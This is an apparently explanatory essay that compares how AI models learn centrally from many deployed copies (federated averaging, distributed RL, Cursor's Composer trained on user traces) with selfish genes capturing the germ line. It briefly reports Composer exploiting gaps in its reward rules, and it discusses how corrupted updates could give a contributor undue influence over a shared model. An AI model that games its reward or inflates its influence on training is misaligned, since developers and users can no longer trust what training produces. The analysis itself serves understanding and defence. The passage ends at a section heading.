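# Learning centrally from many agents' experience, and how the central update can be captured

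## How does the experience of many agents end up in one model?

A widely used AI model today consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs score better by some measure. Copies of one model can run on millions of machines at once, and because every copy has the same weights, a developer can change them and send the change to every copy.

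In central learning, many machines, people or copies of a model act separately, and one procedure, the central process, turns the records of what happened into a single change to the shared weights. A contributor is anyone or anything whose experience feeds that change, such as a phone, a running copy of a coding agent, a user or a hospital. An update is a proposed change to the weights, an aggregation rule is the formula that combines many updates into one, and a checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that developers can test, release or go back to.

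A lesson that one agent learns can reach all the others this way, and so can a bias. Biologists have long studied a similar problem in genes that spread by skewing which genes pass into eggs and sperm, without benefiting the organism. How similar the two cases are depends on what is sent to the centre, which varies considerably among current systems.

### Federated learning: devices send weight changes

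McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type and photograph is good training material, but it is private and bulky, so they proposed to leave it on the phone and move the training there. Each round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current weights.
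2. Each device trains those weights on its own data for a few passes, by gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error).
3. Each device sends the resulting weights back.
4. The server averages what it receives, counting each device in proportion to the number of training examples it holds.

The rule in the last step, federated averaging, is easiest to read as a sum of changes:

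$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the old weights, $n_k$ is the number of examples on device $k$, $n$ is the total across the devices in the round, and $u_k$ is that device's update, its final weights minus its starting weights. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of whole models, which gives the same result because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one. Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one weight are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. The weight changes by 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.06, or +0.05.

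Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images from a different random starting point. When they started both networks from the same point, the average did much better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server starts every round by sending out identical weights.

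A device's owner, malicious software or a hardware fault can change what the device sends. The server never sees the device's data, so it cannot recompute the update to check it, or verify the example count $n_k$. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical problems of a real deployment but left them outside the scope of their paper. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) reviews more than 200 papers on attacks and defences, and still describes federated averaging as the most widely used rule. It also points out that honest contributors send different updates because their data differ, a problem called heterogeneity that cryptography cannot remove. A phone whose owner writes in two languages will send an unusual but honest update, and this kind of variation makes dishonest updates harder to detect.

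The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that in July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that had learned from user data was trained through federated learning with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise during training, so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, now in production, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of sending weight changes. The data can be decrypted only inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a server's processor that hide their contents from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running. Each upload carries a policy naming the programs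 that may process it, and Google publishes those policies in a public log. The whole training loop then runs on the server. The Google team still calls this federated learning, under a definition it proposed in 2024 that depends on who controls the data and no longer on where the computing happens.

A hijacked phone has less control over the update in the newer system. In the older one, it could submit any list of numbers as its update. In the newer one, it submits examples, and a published program uses them to calculate how the weights should change. But the server can't verify that anybody really typed the text, because the proof of honesty only lets the phone's owner check the server's program. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, a system from Intel that runs the check in the other direction, using sealed hardware on the contributors' side so that the server can confirm what code produced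 an update.

The new Gboard system also changes how often each phone contributes. The old system limited a phone to one contribution in a set period, such as 144 hours. Within that limit, the number of rounds a phone joined depended on when it was available. The new system collects all the uploads in advance, so the server can schedule every device to take part equally often. The purpose is privacy, but the schedule also makes it unusually clear how much each contributor is supposed to count.

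### Distributed reinforcement learning: machines send scored answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. One attempt by a coding agent can take hundreds of steps, so developers use many machines to generate attempts and others to compute the changes to the model's weights.

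Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a working example. Cursor makes an AI code editor, and Composer is its coding model. For each training problem, a set of machines runs a group of attempts in simulated coding sessions. Attempts are rewarded for correct code, brevity and good engineering practice, and separate training machines use the scored attempts to update the model's weights. Because the attempts are long, the machines running them can load new weights partway through one, which keeps the recorded attempts close to what the current model would do.

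Each attempt is weighted by how much better or worse it scored than the others in its group, and small choices in that formula decide which behaviours are encouraged or discouraged. A common version divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. After the division, the two right answers count for +1 each and the two wrong ones for −1. Now suppose all four are right, but one loses a hundredth of a point on style, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. After the division, the last attempt counts for about −1.7, so it is discouraged more strongly than a wrong answer in the first group. Cursor, which dropped the division, describes this degenerate case, in which trivial differences dominate when every attempt is equally correct. It also removed a length adjustment that biased the model's training by how long an answer was. The aggregation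 rule gave some differences far more weight than anyone wanted, even though no one was attacking the system.

In this design, one developer controls all the machines, so there are no anonymous contributors, unlike with phones. Someone who wanted to alter what reaches the centre would have to tamper with the training problems, the scoring code, or the starting model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that Cursor did not train. The model being trained also influences what reaches the centre, because it writes the attempts it learns from.

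### Fleet-wide fine-tuning: deployed copies send traces

Imitation sessions leave out the user, who is the hardest part to simulate. In the remaining design, the model therefore learns from deployment. Copies of the model work for real users, and the developer collects traces, which are records of what each agent saw, did and was told in response.

Cursor built this first for Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which at the time handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified case. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

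$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training favours a suggestion only where the user has at least a one in four chance of taking it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Each round of deployment and data collection took an hour and a half to two hours.

Composer acts as an agent, reading files, running commands and changing code over many steps, and its traces are correspondingly richer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

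1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions and boils them down into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights, given the feedback those signals imply.
4. Cursor runs the adjusted model against its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, to look for significant regressions.
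5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes out to users and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several new versions in a day. Speed matters because the method estimates how to change the weights from the behaviour of the model being trained, and the estimate holds only if that same model produced the data. So after each update, Cursor has to deploy the new model to collect fresh traces. Most interactions are short and the user reacts within an hour, which helps keep the cycle fast. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs.

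Jackson and colleagues report three results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they are reported without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also seem closely related to the signals the loop trains on, so they are decent evidence that the loop moves the model in the intended direction but weaker evidence that the code got better.

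The contributors here are Cursor's customers. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store and train on the code, prompts and editor actions of anyone who turns "Privacy Mode" off. These users shape the trace with every request, acceptance and complaint. Anyone who wrote a file the agent read also shapes it, as does the model, whose own actions make up much of the trace. Jackson and colleagues found Composer exploiting gaps in its reward rules.

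### Most large models still change in discrete releases

Cursor's pace is unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrasted it with other providers, most of which trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and released a new model to users every few months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard life of a large language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model's weights don't change while people are using it. It may look things up in earlier chats or uploaded documents, but that changes only its input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

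Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* treats this as a great waste. By its estimate, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes on running models for users, and almost none of what happens there improves the model. That probably overstates the waste a little, because developers may collect feedback from a frozen model, fine-tune a successor on it and release that, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. Successive models then still learn from users' experience, but in batches, with more time for testing in between.

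Cursor has also used the slower route. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work. All of that fleet experience arrived in a single named release. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product has been called Grok Build since 30 November. The five-hour cycle was documented for Composer before the sale and may not apply to everything sold under the new name.

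### Germ line, soma and the barrier between them

In most familiar animals, cells separate early in life into the germ line and the soma. The germ line consists of the cells whose descendants can become eggs or sperm. All other cells, such as those in the skin, liver and brain, make up the soma and die with the body. In humans, the germ line separates within the first weeks of embryonic life.

The German biologist August Weismann argued in the 1880s and 1890s that heredity runs through the germ line alone. Germ cells give rise to the body, but changes to the body do not pass back into the germ cells, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles built up by work. Weismann cut the tails off mice for five generations, and the young were still born with full-length tails. This was a rather weak test, since his opponents believed that the effects of use and disuse were inherited, and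 amputation is neither. Biologists now call the rule the Weismann barrier, and it has held up well for DNA, because bodily experience does not normally change the sequence that offspring receive.

It has partial exceptions. Plants don't set aside a germ line early. Their flowers grow from shoot tips that may have been dividing for years, so a mutation in a branch can end up in its seeds. Sponges, corals and many flatworms keep stem cells that can produce body cells or gametes as needed. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, RNA molecules made in nerve cells can reach the germ cells and silence matching genes in the offspring, sometimes for several generations. In mice, a father's diet can alter the small RNAs in his sperm and, with them, his offspring's metabolism. Most such effects fade within a few generations, and they change how genes are used without changing the genes. Researchers dispute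 how much of this happens in humans.

Charles Darwin had instead proposed pangenesis, in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). This was the hypothesis that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. A part altered by use would throw off altered particles, so offspring would inherit the effects of experience. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and then breeding them. The litters showed no trace of the donors. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in blood, but the hypothesis did not regain support.

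Pangenesis describes central learning surprisingly well, though it was wrong as biology. Every deployed copy sends back something formed by its own experience, and the next checkpoint combines these contributions. A frozen model fits Weismann's picture until the developer retrains it, perhaps on a few months of experience, and then freezes it again. Composer was retrained about every five hours. Unlike Darwin's particles, which went to the next generation, a new checkpoint replaces the copies whose experience went into it. A developer also chooses which traces count and can discard a bad checkpoint, whereas no one selected among the gemmules.

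### What separation achieves, and what capture means

A liver cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster may leave many descendants, but they all die when the body does. Liver cells don't become sperm or eggs, so the cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the copies in the germ line. The cell can help those copies only by helping the whole animal reproduce.

Leo Buss's central argument in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) was that cell lineages can always arise that multiply at the body's expense, and that setting the germ line aside early keeps them out of the next generation. Richard Michod, in *Darwinian Dynamics* (1999), modelled this conflict using population genetics and asked when genes that limit competition among an organism's cells, for instance by creating a germ line, would spread. The effect of early separation is much less disputed than whether germ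 lines evolved because of it. Plants and corals manage without early separation, and a germ line that divides less often also collects fewer copying errors, which would be an advantage even if no cells multiplied at the body's expense.

Deployed copies of a model, like liver cells, have no separate line of descent. The next checkpoint overwrites whatever a copy of Composer did in a user's editor, except for what reaches the shared update. In federated averaging, a phone holds its own weights for part of a round, until the server's next set replaces them. But a liver cell cannot write to the germ line, whereas a deployed copy can affect the shared model because the system is designed to send its experience back. This leaves one route to selfish gain, which is for a contributor to make what it sends count for more in the update. Gain here does not imply intention. A gene gains when it becomes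 more common, and a learned behaviour gains when the next checkpoint shows more of it. Biology has a close parallel in meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair half of the eggs or sperm.

Capture, then, means that a contributor or a behaviour gains more say over the shared model than the designers of the aggregation rule meant it to have, at the others' expense. For federated averaging one can put a number on "say". Write $p_k$ for contributor $k$'s share of the data, and compare the new weights with those the server would have got by leaving that contributor out and averaging the rest. The difference is

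$$p_k\,(u_k - \bar{u}_{-k}),$$

where $\bar{u}_{-k}$ is the weighted average of everyone else's updates. In the example of the three phones, the one with 100 examples shifted the weight by about 0.017. The rule fixes the share $p_k$. It sets no limit on how far $u_k$ may lie from the rest, and it has no way of telling whether the distance comes from unusual data or from an invented number.

Capture therefore means undue influence, and a participant can be influential or unusual without it. The bilingual phone owner with a tenth of the data should get a tenth of the influence, even if the others would have preferred a keyboard that knew one language. If the same owner reports ten times the data they have, that is capture. Capture is harder to identify when the model learns from traces and user reactions. A programmer who works with an agent all day sends far more of them than a hobbyist does,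 and whether the extra influence is undue depends on whether the developer meant to give equal weight to each interaction or to each person.

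## How do selfish genes and cells capture a germ line, and what stops them?

Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm gets only one of the two. Meiosis, the cell division that halves the set, normally gives both copies an equal chance of being passed on. If the copies carry different versions of a gene (alleles), each allele's fair share is therefore about half of the eggs or sperm.

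When a carrier's two alleles have an equal chance of being inherited, an allele can usually become more common only by helping its carriers leave more offspring. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) point out in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* that these equal chances let natural selection test every allele fairly. A meiotic driver, which may be one allele or a longer stretch of chromosome, is passed to more than half of its carrier's offspring and can therefore spread even when its carriers leave fewer of them, which is all biologists mean when they call it selfish.

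Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, describe two ways that drivers get inherited more often than chance predicts. Some exploit female meiosis, in which only one of the products becomes an egg. In the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, one version of the centromere, the part of a chromosome that the cell's machinery pulls on, tends to end up in the egg. Other drivers kill the sperm or spores that lack them. Most of this killing happens after meiosis, but biologists call both kinds "meiotic drive".

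Geneticists have studied drive since the 1920s and have found it in insects, fungi, plants and mammals. Whether humans have it is still unclear. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) cites a new review by Dai and Costain, who found most reports of human drive preliminary or contradictory.

### When can a harmful driver spread?

Scott and West (2019) give a simple model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. A carrier with one copy of the driver passes it to a proportion $(1+t)/2$ of its offspring, where $t$ ranges from 0 (fair transmission) to 1 (every offspring gets the driver). The driver also reduces the carrier's number of offspring to $1-c$ times that of a non-carrier.

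Consider a driver that is still rare, in a population of steady size. The average animal leaves two offspring. An ordinary allele present in one copy passes to one of them, so its numbers stay level. A driver's carrier leaves $2(1-c)$ offspring and passes the driver to $(1+t)/2$ of them, so each generation the number of drivers changes by a factor of

$$2(1-c)\cdot\frac{1+t}{2} = (1+t)(1-c).$$

The driver spreads if this factor is above 1, which rearranges to

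$$c < t(1-c).$$

The left-hand side is the number of offspring the driver loses because its carriers reproduce less, and the right-hand side is the number it gains through its bias. Solving for $c$ gives $t/(1+t)$, the largest reduction in its carriers' reproduction that the driver can withstand.

If $t = 0.9$, 95% of a carrier's offspring inherit the driver, and it will spread as long as it reduces the carrier's number of offspring by less than 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. With a 30% reduction, the growth factor is 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33 per generation, so a driver on one chromosome in 10,000 would be on about 17 in 10,000 ten generations later. A weak driver with $t = 0.1$ spreads only if the reduction is below about 9%, and even a perfect driver spreads only if it is below 50%.

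Once the driver is common, some carriers have two copies, and the growth factor no longer holds. Scott and West's full equation for its frequency $p$ is

$$p' = \frac{(1-c)\left[p^2 + p(1-p)(1+t)\right]}{\bar{w}},$$

where $p'$ is the frequency in the next generation and $\bar{w}$ is the population's average reproductive success, with non-carriers counted as 1. In the example, a driver that has reached 50% goes to about 65% in one generation. The model assumes that two copies do no more harm than one, and under that assumption a driver that starts to spread always takes over completely. By then there are no rival alleles left for it to beat. The bias is worth nothing, and every animal still pays the 30%.

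Real drivers often stop spreading earlier. Bravo Núñez and colleagues note that several sit close to mutations that do little harm in one copy but cause sterility or death in two. As such a driver becomes more common, more organisms inherit two copies of it, and usually two copies of the nearby mutations as well.

### Segregation Distorter, a killer of rival sperm

One of the best-studied drivers is Segregation Distorter (SD), a set of linked genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In a male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary one, most of the sperm with the ordinary chromosome die, so nearly all his offspring inherit SD.

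*Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarises what geneticists know about how Segregation Distorter (SD) works. The main killer gene is a shortened duplicate of *RanGAP*, whose normal protein helps to control traffic into and out of the cell nucleus. The shortened protein still works as an enzyme but is misplaced inside the nucleus. Its target is Responder, a sequence of about 120 DNA letters that repeats many times. Chromosomes with fewer than 100 repeats are insensitive, those with roughly 300 to 1,500 are sensitive, and those with more than about 2,000 are extremely sensitive. Sperm with a sensitive chromosome fail to pack their DNA properly. The SD chromosome has an insensitive version of Responder, so sperm that carry this chromosome survive.

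The killer and the safe target have to stay on the same chromosome. Chromosome pairs normally swap segments early in meiosis, and a swap could put the killer on a chromosome with a sensitive target. That chromosome would then destroy the sperm that carry it. Most SD chromosomes have inversions, segments that have flipped end to end, which prevent swapping across the region. Without swapping, selection can no longer separate the good mutations in that region from the bad ones, so harmful mutations tend to accumulate.

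Edvalson and colleagues confirmed the killer gene's role by deleting the gene from one SD chromosome, SD-Mad. Transmission fell to 54%, close to the fair 50%. It is still unclear how the protein targets Responder. In testes where SD-Mad was killing sperm, they found about half the usual amount of small RNA molecules made from Responder, and making the flies produce more Responder RNA weakened the drive. A second SD chromosome, with the same killer gene but different inversions, showed neither effect. The same driver can apparently work in more than one way, so one countermeasure is less likely to stop all its variants.

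In fission yeast, the gene *wtf13* makes both a poison, which spreads to all four spores produced by a meiosis, and an antidote, which stays in the spores that inherit the gene. When Bravo Núñez and colleagues put *wtf13* into a strain that lacked it, 97% of the surviving spores inherited it. The strain also became much less fertile, because spores without the gene died.

### Sperm stem cells that multiply in ageing testes

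A driver gains when its carrier makes eggs or sperm, but a line of cells can gain earlier, by supplying more than its share of the cells that enter meiosis. Separating the germ line from the soma does not prevent this, because the competing cells are already in the germ line.

Human sperm come from stem cells in the testis that divide about every 16 days throughout adult life. *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* (Wood and Goriely, 2022) estimates that the DNA in a man's sperm has been copied about 350 times by age 25 and about 750 times by age 45. Most copying errors don't affect the stem cell, but a few give it an advantage, perhaps by making it more likely to divide into two stem cells instead of producing a cell that goes on to form sperm. Its descendants then spread, and a growing share of the man's sperm carries the mutation.

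Wood and Goriely call this "selfish selection". It explains why the mutations behind certain genetic disorders, including achondroplasia (a common form of dwarfism) and Apert syndrome (in which the bones of the skull fuse too early), can appear in children up to 1,000 times more often than the normal error rate predicts. The stem cells seem to make these errors at the usual rate, but the cells that have them then multiply. The disorders mostly appear in children of healthy parents. The new mutation almost always comes from the father, and these fathers are on average two to seven years older than other fathers.

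Maher, Ralph and colleagues looked for the spreading cells directly in *Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes* (2018). They searched 276 small pieces of testis from five men (median age 83) for mutations at known trouble spots in 67 genes, and confirmed 61 different mutations. The same mutation often appeared in several neighbouring pieces, as expected if a mutant cell's descendants were spreading along one of the long, coiled tubes in which sperm develop.

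The effect is harder to measure in sperm, because most of these mutations occur in very few cells and ordinary sequencing makes too many errors to find them. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, used a method that reads both strands of each DNA molecule, which makes errors much easier to recognise. They studied 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75, and compared mutations that change a protein with those that don't to detect selection. If no mutation affected a stem cell's success, the two kinds would appear in the proportions expected from copying errors alone. An excess of protein-changing mutations in a gene suggests that some of them helped the stem cell multiply.

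They found 40 genes with such an excess, 31 of them new to the list. Their estimates for the share of sperm with each kind of mutation were:

| Sperm with a mutation that is | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| known to favour the stem cell | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| likely to cause disease | 2% | 4.5% |
| likely to cause disease, expected from copying errors alone | 0.73% | 1.6% |

The first two rows overlap because about two-thirds of the mutations that favour the stem cell are also likely to cause disease. Across all the men, 3.3% of sperm had a mutation likely to cause disease. Copying errors accounted for about a third of that, mutations known to favour the stem cell accounted for another third, and the rest had no established cause. Neville and colleagues suspect that mutations in other, still unidentified genes also favour the stem cell.

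*Hotspots of human mutation point to clonal expansions in spermatogonia* (2025) provides separate evidence from human genetic data. It identified 40 candidate genes, 11 of which also reached full significance in the sperm study. This supports the general effect more strongly than it supports any particular list of genes.

All men, not just an unlucky few, seem to carry many small lines of cells with favoured mutations. Neville, Neuser and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, examined sperm from 127 fathers whose children had developmental disorders caused by new mutations. Known favoured mutations were in about 0.35% of sperm at age 30 and 2.0% at 60, closely matching the increase in other men. In 13 families, a mutation of this type had caused the child's disorder, but sequencing did not detect it in any of those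 fathers' sperm, so they evidently did not have an unusually large mutant line.

Mutant cells take over less of the germ line than of some other tissues. In skin, the oesophagus and the lining of the womb, 30 to 50% of cells often have a mutation that favours their own growth. The 2025 sperm study puts the figure at 1 to 3% of sperm in middle-aged and older men. It suggests the share is low because sperm collect mutations about eight times more slowly than blood cells do, and because the walls of the tubes probably limit how far a mutant line can spread.

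A mutation that gains an advantage inside the testis usually loses it in the next generation, because people who inherit the mutation tend to have fewer children. Of 31 genes in which disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm, 27 had fewer such mutations than expected in the general population. In the other four genes, disabling mutations were also more common than expected in the population. Selection against those mutations seems too weak to remove them as fast as ageing testes produce them.

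### One colony's stem cells in another's body

The stem cells that make a man's sperm are his own, but in *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea squirt that lives in colonies, one animal's germ line can replace another's.

A colony consists of many genetically identical bodies that share blood vessels. Each week, new bodies grow as buds. The stem cells that make eggs and sperm stay mobile throughout the colony's life, and for about 48 hours each week they move from the old bodies into the new ones. When two colonies grow into contact, their blood vessels fuse if the colonies share at least one allele of *fuhc*, a highly variable gene. Otherwise, the colonies reject each other.

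After fusion, stem cells can cross from one colony to the other. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) describes two possible outcomes. If the two colonies' stem cells are evenly matched, both contribute eggs and sperm throughout the joined colony. In other pairs, one colony's stem cells take over completely. The losing colony's bodies go on feeding and growing, but they produce only the winner's eggs and sperm. This can last for years, even after researchers cut the two colonies apart.

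Fentress and De Tomaso looked for complete takeovers by joining pieces of different colonies and later testing which colony's cells had formed the testes. They found three winner–loser pairs, 15% of the fusible pairs they tested. The same colony won each time they repeated a pairing, and the ability to win is heritable and lies in the stem cells. Stem cells transplanted from a winner into a loser contribute to the loser's eggs and sperm, but stem cells transplanted the other way don't contribute to the winner's. In laboratory dishes, the winners' cells migrated faster and in larger clusters, so they may win partly by reaching the new bodies first. Winning in these ways doesn't require a colony to be better at feeding, growing or surviving.

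The fusion rule limits the damage. Because *fuhc* has so many alleles, unrelated colonies seldom share one, so they rarely fuse. A colony that loses its germ line has usually lost it to a relative, which will pass on many of the same genes. Buss argued that such recognition systems evolved to keep parasitic cells out.

Some DNA reaches the egg without its cell line outcompeting others. In a fruit fly's ovary, nurse cells make supplies and pass them into the developing egg through small channels. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that multiply by way of RNA copies. Wang, Dou and colleagues reported in 2018 that some of them become active mainly in the nurse cells, then reach the egg through these channels and insert new copies into its DNA.

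### The parliament of genes

Most genes gain nothing from a driver elsewhere in the genome. They still pass into half of the eggs or sperm, and they lose when the carrier has fewer offspring. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that this should keep selfish genes under control. A mutation that silences a harmful driver will tend to spread, and it could arise in many more places because the genes that lose greatly outnumber those that gain. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small cabal, with the vote standing for natural selection acting separately on each gene.

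Scott and West tested the argument on what they call trait distorters, genes that gain by shifting a trait away from the value that would give the organism the most offspring. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that causes a male to have mostly daughters. Scott and West then added a suppressor, an allele on another chromosome that switches the distorter off.

Suppose the distorter has spread through the whole population, so that every animal pays its cost, $c$. An animal with the suppressor avoids that cost and pays the cost of suppression, $c_{\text{sup}}$, instead. The number of suppressors changes each generation by a factor of

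$$\frac{1-c_{\text{sup}}}{1-c},$$

so the suppressor spreads if

$$c_{\text{sup}} < c.$$

If the distorter reduces fitness by 30%, as in the earlier example, a suppressor that reduces fitness by 2% would grow by a factor of 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, per generation. A suppressor only has to reduce fitness by less than the harm it prevents, however strong the distorter's transmission bias, $t$, because $t$ doesn't appear in the condition.

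The distorter's fate depends on when the suppressor is active. In the main version of the model, the suppressor acts only in animals that have the distorter, and it slightly reduces their fitness. The distorter no longer has a bias to offset this disadvantage, so it eventually disappears. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter makes no difference to its carriers and can remain in the population.

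This produces a sharp threshold. If a distorter reduces fitness less than suppressing it would, it persists, but by definition it does little harm. Above the threshold, suppressors spread and remove it, usually faster the stronger it is. Distorters also tend to evolve towards the threshold, because a stronger version displaces a weaker one as long as its extra transmission outweighs its extra harm. The stronger version is often harmful enough for a suppressor to spread.

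All of this depends on suppression doing little harm to the organism's fitness, and there is some evidence that it does little. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, the suppressor *Nmy* produces small RNA molecules that destroy the messenger RNA made from the sex-ratio distorter *Dox*, and Scott and West expect this to have a negligible effect on fitness. Presgraves and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, note that *Nmy* is a rearranged copy of *Dox*, and that suppressors fairly often derive from the distorters they silence. A distorter that makes extra copies of itself may therefore provide the sequence from which its suppressor evolves.

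The yeast work complicates the idea that a majority acts for the common good. Bravo Núñez and colleagues found that *wtf18-2*, a relative of the driver *wtf13*, makes only an antidote. When they paired it with the driver, fertility returned to normal and both genes were passed on fairly. But the antidote protects only the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*. When the researchers paired *wtf18-2* with an altered *wtf13* that made only the poison, 96% of the surviving spores carried *wtf18-2*. This suppressor can therefore benefit directly from the killing, whether or not the organism benefits.

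Scott and West also asked how much distortion would remain over long periods, as new distorters and suppressors keep appearing. For distorters strong enough to provoke suppression, the average is approximately

$$k \cdot \frac{\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}.$$

Here $k$ is the distorter's full effect and $\theta$ is the share of the genome that would gain from it. A gene produces new distorters at rate $\rho_D$ and new suppressors at rate $\rho_S$. The fraction multiplying $k$ is the proportion of time for which a distorter acts before its suppressor arises. Scott and West estimate that about 4% of genes in women would gain from a bias towards daughters. If distorters and suppressors arise equally easily, the average distortion would be 0.04/0.96, or about 4% of the full effect. Genome size cancels out because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors.

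The assumption that suppressors are as easy to produce as distorters is a large one. If suppressors were 20 times harder to produce, the same formula would give over 80%. The formula becomes unreliable in that range because it assumes that each distorter disappears before the next one arrives, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. The majority's advantage in numbers helps only if some of its members can produce a working suppressor.

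### Why Segregation Distorter stays rare

Scott and West explicitly distinguish SD from the genes in their argument, because SD gains by killing rival sperm and not by changing a bodily trait. Any harm to the male reduces the transmission of SD and every other gene, so selection across the whole genome, including the SD chromosome, favours reducing that harm. SD therefore can't show whether the majority controls an organism's traits. But SD does reduce fitness, and a suppressor that prevents this with little fitness loss of its own should still spread.

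SD is present in fruit fly populations around the world but makes up less than 10% of the relevant chromosomes in each, which is surprisingly low for a driver that can pass to nearly all of a male's offspring. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina.

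The population had apparently not lost SD's target, the Responder repeats. Chang and colleagues estimated the number of repeats in three ways and found averages of roughly 950 to 1,800, well within the sensitive range. Only two of the 90 strains appeared insensitive. Flies apparently can't easily escape SD by losing Responder, perhaps because those without the repeats are less healthy.

They then crossed each strain with flies carrying an SD chromosome from Madison, Wisconsin, marked with a gene for curly wings. They mated the sons that inherited this chromosome and recorded what percentage of their offspring had curly wings. Without suppressors, it was 100%, compared with the 50% expected from fair transmission.

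They did each cross in both directions. A son gets his X chromosome from his mother, so when the mother came from the North Carolina strain, any suppressor on that strain's X could act. When the mother came from the SD stock, her sons inherited an X without suppressors, so only suppressors on the other chromosomes could act.

Chang and colleagues took transmission below 90% as a sign of a suppressor. Transmission fell below that level in 74 of the 88 sensitive strains (84%) with the strain's own X present, and in 51 with the suppressor-free X. The count of 74 comes from the detailed results and covers suppressors on any chromosome. The abstract gives a different total, 52 of 90 strains with suppressors.

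A suppressor in this sense need not restore fair transmission. A strain counts as suppressed even when SD still reaches 85% of the offspring, a bias of $t = 0.7$ in the equation. Transmission also rose with the number of Responder repeats, so some strains below the cutoff may have had less sensitive targets rather than suppressors. It is safer to read the 74 as the number of strains that noticeably resist SD.

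Chang and colleagues traced one strong suppressor to a region of the X chromosome containing 88 genes. SD males with the suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for SD males without it. The suppressor evidently saves sperm, which gives it an advantage wherever SD is present.

Those numbers also suggest that SD might have trouble spreading even without suppressors. If an unharmed male leaves 225 offspring, killing rival sperm reduced these males' offspring by about 54%, more than the 50% loss the equation allows for even a perfect driver. SD got into nearly all of 104 offspring, but fair inheritance would have put it in about 112 of 225, so killing gave it no advantage in this experiment. The males mated in laboratory vials, each with two females, and wild males may have more sperm to spare, so the loss in nature could be quite different. Still, this loss probably limits SD along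 with suppressors, and Chang and colleagues also cite both.

It is less certain that SD made the suppressors common. Texas flies have many suppressors even though SD is absent there, but a Japanese population that also lacks SD does not. Changes in many different genes can weaken SD, so some suppressors may already have been present for other reasons.

### Drivers that have lasted a million years

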